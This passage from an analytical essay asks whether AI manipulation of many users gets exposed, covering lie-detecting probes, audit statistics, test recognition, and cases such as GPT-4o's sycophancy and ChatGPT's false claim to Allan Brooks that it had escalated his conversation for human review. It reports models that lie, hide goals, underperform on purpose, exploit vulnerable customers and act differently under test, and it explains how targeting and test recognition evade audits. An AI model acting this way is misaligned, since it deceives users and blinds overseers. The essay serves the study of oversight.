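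The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers used prompts instead of training to make models hide the user's gender, the first probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing. These two methods apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie, whether it came from prompting or training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training probably caused its decline.

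Better detectors have since regained much of the lost performance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the institute's study. They measured how often a probe ranked a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, where guessing would score 50%. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two that hid beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately did badly at maths. The institute's two probes had each typically scored about 75%.

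Asking the models whether they had answered truthfully, and comparing how likely they were to admit or deny a lie, worked about as well as the new probes. The information was therefore fairly easy to extract, and the institute's near-chance results were partly due to weak detectors. However, both studies tested models that researchers had trained to lie but not to defeat the detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who assert falsehoods, and reports failures on role-play and a reliance on spurious correlations.

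One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers, while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. When the same model denied the goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, so an auditor using a free account would have missed the goal. The probe may have failed there because the model did not treat the goal as its own in that role.

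Even a detector this accurate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, the detector flags 94 of them, along with 198 of the 9,900 honest answers, so about two thirds of its alerts are false. A council could reasonably decide that a single alert doesn't justify cancelling a contract. Unless someone found further evidence, a lie's chance of being exposed could be far lower than its 94% chance of being detected.

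Hollinsworth and colleagues also do not aim to detect misleading but true statements like those of the city's adviser. An auditor might instead ask the adviser directly whether it is trying to influence the vote. It would have to admit this, avoid the question or tell a lie that the detector could catch. But this works only if the adviser knows it is trying to influence the vote. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model with bad goals that it is not aware enough of to report, even if it were honest.

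### Why the results differ

These experiments are easier to reconcile if we consider what evidence each overseer had, not just the capability gap. The wardens could see open pressure, the monitor in the car sale could read the seller's reasoning, and FormalJudge could compare bookings with the user's requirements. Each could succeed against a stronger model because it had access to this evidence. Judges that had to decide whether a well-made story was true did worse, as did lie detectors faced with a kind of lie they had not learned to recognise.

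The studies also measure success differently. A warden can lead someone to the right decision by making them warier, even if it misunderstands what the manipulator is doing, but the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment got credit only for a correct verdict. A warden could therefore halve a manipulator's success and still be too unreliable at detecting manipulation to justify punishing anyone.

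None of these experiments tests the hardest case, in which the overseer can't assess the manipulator's conclusions even with all the available evidence. Participants in the investment task could work out the right fund from odds they could see, and the hotel dates were in the record. If no trustworthy detector can assess the adviser's bridge forecast, better access to its conversations may not help, although a probe might still reveal that the adviser doesn't believe its own forecast.

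A very capable detector may also leave the council with a verdict that nobody there can check. It would then have to trust one AI over another, and residents might not accept the council's decision. A detector is more useful for exposing manipulation if it can point to something people can verify, such as the waiting lists in the neighbouring towns. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its suspicions than when it sent only a general warning of risk.

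## Whether manipulating many people at once makes exposure more likely

The city's adviser has to manipulate thousands of residents to swing a vote, and any one of them might catch it. Even if it could fool every auditor, it might eventually meet a parent who teaches in the next town and knows that the waiting lists fell there too. An optimist could therefore hope that the number of residents involved makes up for overseers' weak detection.

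The arithmetic supports this hope if the conversations are independent. When each one has a chance p of exposing the adviser, the chance of at least one exposure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each conversation independently has a probability p = 0.001 of exposing the manipulation, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 1,000 conversations and over 99.9% for 10,000. Suppose the adviser must manipulate 3,000 people to win, and that it gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it is exposed, so it is deterred once the total risk of exposure reaches 10%. Manipulation is then worthwhile only if the risk in each conversation is below about 1 in 28,000, so residents could collectively deter the adviser even if each of them would almost never catch it.

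### When everyone has the same blind spot

But the residents all talk to the same model, which may use the same tactic on all of them. If one parent can't tell what the model left out, her neighbour probably can't either, for the same reason.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody can detect the adviser's method, and a 20% chance that each target has a 0.005 probability of noticing and exposing it. The average risk per conversation is still 0.001, but the total risk grows very differently as the number of targets increases.

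| People manipulated | Chance of exposure, independent risks | Chance of exposure, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 20.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 20.0% |

The risk of exposure never exceeds 20%, however many people the adviser approaches. That would still deter an adviser with a threshold of 10%. But if the adviser lost only 3 from exposure instead of 9, its threshold would be 25%, and the risk would never be high enough to deter it. The risk also stops growing after about the first thousand people, so an adviser that has already manipulated that many adds almost no risk by manipulating the rest of the city.

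The 20% figure applies when the adviser doesn't know whether its method is detectable. If it can work this out, it will manipulate people only when they can't catch it, and its risk of exposure will be close to zero.

Targeting more people adds most to the risk of exposure when those people know different things. A large population includes statisticians, journalists and recent arrivals from other towns, and some may notice what others miss. But this variety isn't always enough. The Zurich accounts in *Can AI Change Your View?* drew no complaints for months in a forum with millions of members.

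### Many complaints, few of them true

A resident's complaint may not be enough to expose the adviser, because other residents will complain about honest answers. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations are manipulative. If targets notice and report 1% of the manipulative conversations, the overseer gets 100 true complaints. If people also wrongly report 0.1% of the 990,000 honest conversations, the overseer gets 990 false ones. Only about 9% of the 1,090 complaints are then true, and an overseer who investigated a few at random would probably find nothing wrong.

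More conversations make the total number of complaints stronger evidence of manipulation, but they don't make any single complaint more credible. With ten million conversations, the overseer would get 1,000 true complaints among 10,900, the same proportion as with one million. A completely honest system would attract about 1,000 complaints per million conversations, give or take about 30, so 1,090 is suspiciously high. With ten million conversations, the excess would be far too large to be chance.

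A 9% rise in complaints could easily have an innocent cause, such as a news story about manipulative chatbots or a more prominent "report" button. The overseer would have to know the normal rate very precisely, or compare the records behind the complaints to find out which are true.

People may also report less than the assumed 1% of manipulation, because they sometimes like the conversations that are worst for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. An auditor who read 1,000 conversations at random would have at most a 63% chance of seeing at least one such case.

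Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that searched for trouble among the thumbs-down ratings would therefore be less likely to find these conversations. A few users did later regret sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and its results don't imply that Claude was trying to manipulate anyone. But they do suggest that overseers can't rely on unhappy users to identify the worst conversations.

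### Choosing whom to manipulate

The adviser could reduce its risk further by manipulating only people who are unlikely to catch it. Suppose it talks to 50,000 residents, 1,000 of whom trust it completely. If manipulated, each trusting resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing it, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Manipulating everyone makes exposure practically certain. Manipulating only the trusting residents carries a risk of about 1%, far below the adviser's threshold. But it gives up most of the votes it might have won, so this works only if the vote is close.

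Training can produce this kind of selectivity without anyone intending it, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, it acted as a therapist to people tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

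The model treated the two groups differently because they rewarded different answers, not to avoid detection, but this still made its behaviour harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no differently from the original. An auditor posing as an ordinary user would have seen it behave like a good therapist.

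Attempts to fix the training sometimes made the problem less visible. In another setting, a booking assistant whose booking tool failed learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. When Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them. Users will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but they may never suspect that they were manipulated into not making one. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harm.

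The experiment used simulated users and models that are now very old, so its results matter mainly as an early demonstration. Newer models also adapt their pressure to the person, at least when a company tells them to sell something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 15 models act as customer service assistants in 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without sales instructions, then told it to sell the other. They also changed one sentence in the customer's message to say that money was either "extremely tight" or "not an issue".

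Fourteen of the models pushed what the company wanted, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. One model had recommended a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher in all 20 trials. After it was instructed to promote the voucher, it told a customer who was short of money that this made the voucher the better choice.

However, the models didn't pick the people least likely to catch them. In the nine open-source models, instructions to sell raised exploitation 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue, and 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models exploited the situation of customers with nobody to talk to no more than that of customers with family and friends, though isolated customers are presumably less likely to get a warning from a friend. They exploited customers who said they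 were well informed slightly more than those who admitted knowing little. The models seem to have used whatever the customer gave them to exploit, and a model that was trying to avoid detection might choose its targets differently.

Even so, the targeting made detection harder. The best of Jiang and colleagues' detectors, a small model trained for the task, correctly distinguished exploitative from ordinary sales talk 83% of the time. With the open-source models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitation aimed at vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of exploitation aimed at other customers. This may be because a kind reply to someone in trouble also mentions the trouble, so sympathetic and pressuring replies share many words.

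It was even harder to tell who was responsible. When the models were instructed to hide their goal, two people who read 50 replies could tell whether the company had set a goal only 56% and 66% of the time. An overseer might therefore prove that a reply exploited a customer and still not know whether to blame the company or the model. Detectors improved a lot when trained on several styles of concealment, but they did worse on styles they hadn't been trained on.

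GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. The experiment covered only single replies and didn't test whether customers would have followed the advice.

### When everyone gets the same flattery

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how quickly exposure can come when a model treats everyone alike. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

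About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

Before the release, a trial with a much smaller group of users had failed to reveal the problem. Those users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' ratings and went ahead. A weekend of mass use then revealed the problem, which is good evidence that having more users can make exposure more likely.

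But this was an easy case. Anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation, and the model did nothing to hide it. The company that received the complaints also wanted to fix the problem and could do so within days.

Users could also compare the model with the one they had been using a week earlier. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in other leading models. People may have reacted more to the sudden change than to the flattery. If so, a system that gradually became more manipulative would attract less attention, even if it treated everyone the same way.

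OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Williams and colleagues had trained their models on the same kind of signal. If OpenAI's training had taught GPT-4o to flatter only a susceptible 2% of its users, the flattery would still have affected about 10 million people a week, but the other 98% would have seen none to report.

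### News has to reach the next person

A resident who knows that the adviser misled her can stop using it, but losing one user has little effect on the adviser. It loses more if her experience makes other people stop trusting it. Economists call this community enforcement and have studied when it works.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that people who keep changing partners can still sustain cooperation, because cheating one partner leads to punishment by others. This can work even if people know only what has happened to them. As Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, everyone cooperates until somebody cheats them, and then they cheat everyone they meet. Each victim creates more victims, until the breakdown reaches the person who started it.

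But a single person who always cheats can set this off, and a large population almost certainly contains a few. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, therefore look at communities where people recognise their partners and can punish only the guilty. They prove that cooperation still fails if people rarely meet the same partner twice and can't talk to each other. Each meeting reveals only whether one person cooperated or cheated, so keeping track of a whole population takes a number of rounds proportional to its size, and punishment that far off doesn't deter anyone.

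Gossip solves the problem because a warning can reach everyone very quickly if people share their lists of known cheats whenever they meet. If the number of people who have heard the warning doubles with each round of meetings, it reaches a million people in about 20 rounds.

The city's residents have an easier job than the people in this model because they need to track only one adviser. But the model assumes that victims always know when someone has cheated them, and the adviser's victims usually don't. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) instead allow people to misjudge what their partners did, and find that these errors reduce the benefits of cooperation faster in a large community than between two fixed partners.

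Online marketplaces have struggled to spread this kind of news. On eBay, a buyer who has had a bad experience can warn others by rating the seller. In 2006 and 2007, as Wolitzky describes, sellers often retaliated by giving the buyer a bad rating, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from doing this. Sellers can also escape a bad record by rejoining under another name. An AI developer could do something similar by releasing a retrained model under a new name, and users would have to guess how much of the old model's record still applied.

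A company might also choose which parts of its record to reveal. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) models communities whose members choose what to reveal about their own records, and finds that cooperation doesn't always increase when members expect to stay longer. A developer that plans to be in business for decades may therefore have less reason to behave well than one would expect.

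### When more witnesses make a weaker case

Even if all the complaints reach the council, they may not prove that the adviser misled anyone. Suppose two residents each accuse the adviser of misleading them, and the council thinks each accusation is 80% likely to be true. If the accusations are independent, there is a 96% chance that the adviser misled at least one resident. It seems reasonable for the council to cancel the contract on that basis, even though it isn't sure about either accusation.

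Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show how this rule can backfire. In their basic model, an offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, each with its own witness, and witnesses risk retaliation if they accuse him and he is acquitted. If the punishment is severe, the judge in equilibrium convicts only when both witnesses accuse him, so the offender commits at most one offence. Someone who sees an offence then knows that the other witness probably saw nothing and won't support her. She becomes less willing to speak up, while a witness who saw nothing becomes more willing to make a false accusation. The accusations reveal little, and offences become common. With more witnesses, their combined reports are even less informative.

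This qualifies the deterrence formula, in which a larger loss always makes manipulation less attractive because the chance of exposure is fixed. In this model, a harsher punishment makes exposure less likely. Pei and Strulovici find that a milder punishment can deter more offences, and that judging each accusation separately avoids the problem.

Their result matters less when complaining is safe. A resident who reports a chatbot anonymously has little to fear, though a council employee who reports a system her boss paid for might have more. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, are more hopeful, concluding that offenders' tendency to repeat their offences makes accusations more believable. They reach this conclusion by assuming that the offender doesn't adjust how often he offends to avoid conviction.

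If an AI model uses the same trick on thousands of people out of habit, its victims can support one another's stories. But if a city's AI adviser misleads only a few trusting residents, a woman who suspects it and asks her neighbours will hear that it gave them excellent advice.

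## What recorded and comparable conversations can reveal

That woman could also ask her neighbours for their transcripts, or ask the adviser a neighbour's question and see whether she gets the same answer.

An AI system is much easier to check than a human adviser. It usually leaves an exact record, whereas people remember conversations badly and an adviser who misled someone can deny having said it. The same model talks to everyone in the city, or to millions of people if it is a popular chatbot, so a pattern that appears in some conversations will probably appear in others. An auditor can also ask it the same question hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, which a human adviser would soon notice. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps relied on this kind of repetition.

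### How many conversations it takes

In Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment, 40.7% of people steered by a chatbot that hid its intent chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected by chance. About nine in ten didn't notice the steering, but an auditor could detect it by comparing a fairly small number of conversations.

Suppose the auditor has one group of conversations with this chatbot and another with a neutral one, and counts how often people choose a sponsored book in each. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

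n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.20 and 0.407. The value of z₁ depends on how often the auditor is willing to raise a false alarm about a neutral chatbot, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on how often the auditor wants to catch a chatbot that is steering people, and is 0.84 for 80%. This gives 7.85 × 0.401 / 0.0428, or about 74 conversations in each group, and the comparison can work even if none of the readers noticed anything.

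An 80% chance of detection is far above the city adviser's deterrence threshold of 10%. If a positive result were enough to expose the adviser, a 13% chance of such an audit would deter it, even allowing for false alarms. This is a serious problem for step 4 of the sceptic's argument, because an overseer who can't recognise manipulation in any single conversation may still be able to prove that it is happening.

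The auditor may not know what the chatbot is promoting, and so may have to test for many possible goals. Testing for 1,000 goals at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if the chatbot were neutral. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises z₁ to 4.06. As the table shows, this increases the number of conversations needed only a little, while a weaker effect increases it much more.

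| Share choosing the promoted option | Possible goals tested | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 40.7% | 1 | 74 |
| Rises from 20% to 40.7% | 1,000 | 225 |
| Rises from 20% to 40.7% | 1,000,000 | 371 |
| Rises from 20% to 21% | 1 | 25,600 |
| Rises from 20% to 21% | 1,000 | 78,000 |

An auditor can test for many goals without needing many more conversations, because very large differences rarely arise by chance. But the conversations have to cover topics where each goal could affect the AI's replies. A chat about novels can't show whether the AI favors one brand of car. The auditor also has to think of the right goal to test.

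Weak steering is hard to detect because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed. If the city's adviser moved one resident in a hundred, it would win 500 votes among 50,000 residents, which could decide a close vote. Detecting a shift from 20% to 21% takes about 51,000 conversations across both groups, more than one per resident. An auditor could generate that many with software, but a manipulator can still make itself much harder to catch by exerting less influence.

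The adviser's case also lacks a known baseline like the bookshop's 20%, so the auditor has to create one. She could ask the parent's question about waiting lists in two invented cities, one voting on whether to let the adviser run the budget and the other on whether to let a human treasurer run it. An honest adviser should mention the neighbouring towns about equally often in both. If it mentions them 80% of the time when the vote is about the treasurer and 40% of the time when the vote is about the adviser, about 20 conversations of each kind are enough to show the difference.

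Even if every answer was true, residents could compare the two sets and see what was missing. The comparison would show that the adviser's answers depend on its own stake in the result. That may be enough to turn residents against the adviser, even though the comparison wouldn't show that it intended to mislead anyone or changed any votes.

### Steering that an average hides

Averages hide steering that pushes different people in opposite directions. Suppose an honest adviser would remind half of residents about the date of the vote, whatever their views, while a manipulative one reminds 70% of those likely to vote yes and 30% of those likely to vote no. If the two groups are the same size, the manipulative adviser still reminds 50% of residents overall, so the average stays the same however many conversations overseers examine.

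An auditor who separates residents into the two sides needs only about 90 conversations from each to tell a 70% reminder rate from a 50% one, but she has to know which trait to divide them by. If she has one answer per resident and no information about the residents, the manipulative adviser's record looks the same as the honest one's. Asking the same question repeatedly with each resident's history would help, because it would show that the manipulative adviser gives the reminder much more often to some residents than to others.

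Targeting a small group of users dilutes the overall effect instead of cancelling it. If a chatbot steers only 2% of users and raises their choice of the promoted option from 20% to 40.7%, the overall share rises to just 20.4%. An auditor would need about 148,000 conversations in each comparison group to detect that rise, but only 74 if they knew which users to look at. Williams and colleagues' training experiment produced a model that singled out a group this small, so the problem could arise even if the manipulator isn't trying to avoid audits.

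Personalisation makes the comparison harder to interpret. An adviser that remembers people has good reasons to give them different answers. For example, it should suggest different schools to a parent who once asked about wheelchair access than to her neighbour. If the two compare transcripts and find that the adviser mentioned the neighbouring towns to only one of them, they can't easily tell whether it was manipulating someone or responding to what each had asked before.

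Memory also makes it harder to imitate a real user. A new test account has no history, so it won't receive the answers the adviser gives to someone who has trusted it for a year. The best comparison would copy a willing resident's whole history, change one fact, such as who benefits from the vote, and rerun the last question many times. An outsider would need the developer's help, and the developer would need to have kept the version of the model the resident used. If that version is gone, people can still read the old conversation, and perhaps better models can later, but nobody can rerun it.

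### When the model suspects a test

A model that can recognise tests can escape detection in the comparison by behaving honestly in both groups. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour, which makes them harder to evaluate from their answers alone. It therefore argues for access to the models' internals.

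Such recognition can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), new training cut the rate at which the company's o3 model withheld or distorted important information in tests from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement might come from the model getting better at noticing it was being tested.

An auditor can make up for a chatbot recognising some tests by running more conversations, but not if it recognises all of them. Suppose the chatbot from the book experiment recognised 90% of tests and behaved neutrally in them. In the audit, the share choosing a sponsored book would then rise from 20% to only 22.1%, and the auditor would need about 6,100 conversations in each group instead of 74.

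Overseers can use real conversations to make tests harder for a model to recognise. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays users' past conversations, with privacy protections, to an unreleased model. According to OpenAI, this improved its estimates of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. An auditor can also study what a released model said to real users. If the model treated all of those conversations as possible tests, it would have to behave well in all of them, which is what overseers want.

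### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Some developers already search real conversations for harm. Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It also summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could see what was happening without reading any individual's messages.

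Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort people's beliefs, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In the belief cases, Claude mostly agreed emphatically with what people already thought, for instance that someone was persecuting them, and seldom invented facts. People usually asked for these judgements, and Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing them in a chosen direction.

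The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of the conversations (about 720 in a single week's sample), people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% (about 270) they seemed to have acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because a conversation records what Claude said but seldom what the person did next. Someone who sends a message Claude drafted and regrets it a month later may never tell Claude.

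Users generally rated the riskier conversations favourably, except when they showed signs of regret. Conversations in which someone had acted against their values, or taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own, got fewer thumbs-up than average. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A developer can therefore learn from a thumbs-down that someone regrets what happened, but a person who still believes something false has no reason to give one. The conversation records contain evidence of this harm that is missing from the ratings.

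The classifiers were imperfect. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, where "mild" is within one step of every rating except "severe". The first filter also wrongly removed about one in ten of the conversations that should have gone on to Opus. And because a Claude model rated the output of other Claude models, errors they shared could have gone unnoticed, although the comparison with human ratings offers some protection.

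The study also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, partly for privacy reasons, so it would have missed a belief that shifted slightly in each of fifty chats. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges. The study also had no comparison group, because it looked for conversations that were bad in themselves. Such a search would treat the city adviser's remark about waiting lists as an ordinary helpful answer.

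To find out whether conversations with potential for distortion were becoming more common, the researchers needed data from the previous year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that Claude's behaviour had changed, that people had become more willing to confide in it, or that different people were leaving ratings. A random sample of ordinary conversations from each month would have ruled out the last explanation.

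### A million words with one user

A single long conversation can reveal things that a search through short ones would miss. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted about three weeks and exceeded a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and described it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

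Adler ran part of it through classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with the MIT Media Lab and then made public. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes that research. According to Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* explains that these figures come from a sample of 200 messages. They don't show how unusual the conversation was, because the classifiers might also flag a lot of agreement in ordinary chats. But rates this high over such a long conversation would have given OpenAI a good reason to look at it.

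It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on users' conversations at the time. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler said that the company had tools that could detect the problem, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety process. Either way, the tools existed and nobody acted on them.

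Brooks eventually worked out what had happened, with help from Google's Gemini. Any user can make this simple comparison between two companies' chatbots, and it works best when the models don't share the same fault. He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

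None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send a conversation for human review and can't see whether any automatic system has flagged it. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. Someone who knew less about the company could easily have believed that the complaint was being handled and taken no further action.

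Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered them the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the second was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, was no more successful. OpenAI later told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

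Brooks had detected the deception and had an exact record of it, but exposure came only after he took the record to other people. Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* wrote about him and put him in touch with Adler. With the transcript, Adler could check each of ChatGPT's promises against what OpenAI said the system could do. Without it, Brooks would have had only his memory of a month when he believed he was saving the world.

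### Who can read the records

Developers are in the best position to make comparisons because they hold conversations from all their users, can rerun them on the same model and can change the model's instructions. They also have the most to lose from bad results. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Anthropic did publish unflattering findings about Claude, but outsiders can't tell what other companies have found and not published.

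Users can read and share their own conversations, but they can't see anyone else's unless people pool them. Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are hard to audit without access to their logs, objectives and constraints. Still, pooled transcripts from 150 volunteers are enough to detect steering as strong as in the book experiment, if half of the volunteers use a suitable neutral system.

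Courts can force a company to hand over recorded conversations. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, other news organisations and authors, the plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, about 0.5% of those it had kept. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the conversations that involved those works. On 5 January 2026, federal judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the whole sample, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The court accepted that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works could show whether ChatGPT competes with them.

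Anyone looking for manipulation would also need the whole sample, because a keyword search finds only what the searcher already suspects. If one in a thousand of the 20 million conversations concerned a particular choice, an auditor could divide those 20,000 into two equal groups and detect a shift from 20% to about 21.6%. The groups would have to be comparable, which is hard to ensure when users decide what to ask. The lawyers in this case are looking for copied journalism, and a protective order governs the material they receive.

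The dispute also shows how hard it can be to obtain usable records. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that OpenAI already held about 78 million anonymised conversations internally, and that heavy redactions had made the sample it gave them unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report). OpenAI denied breaking the order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, August 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

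Regulators can also demand documents, as the Federal Trade Commission has done with Anthropic and OpenAI, and governments can sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. But investigations and lawsuits usually begin after something has visibly gone wrong, so they are less likely to find manipulation that nobody has had reason to complain about.

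### What the new outside assessors can see

Outside assessors could investigate before anyone complains. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. However, the METR employees can't access customer data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

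OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

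These assessments concentrate on training and internal use. They might reveal that a model tends to manipulate people, and they can include the kind of comparison described above without any customer's records. But they don't appear to give anyone outside the company a general right to search users' conversations, where a tendency to manipulate only a few trusting people would be easiest to confirm.

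Critics have focused on other limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with employees who weren't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

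The publication rules matter most for exposure. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. An assessor might therefore detect manipulation and be able to announce it, but not show the evidence. That would probably still count as exposure if people trusted the assessor, but the company chose the assessor, so sceptical readers have a reason to doubt reassuring reports in particular.

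According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

### What it costs to keep the records

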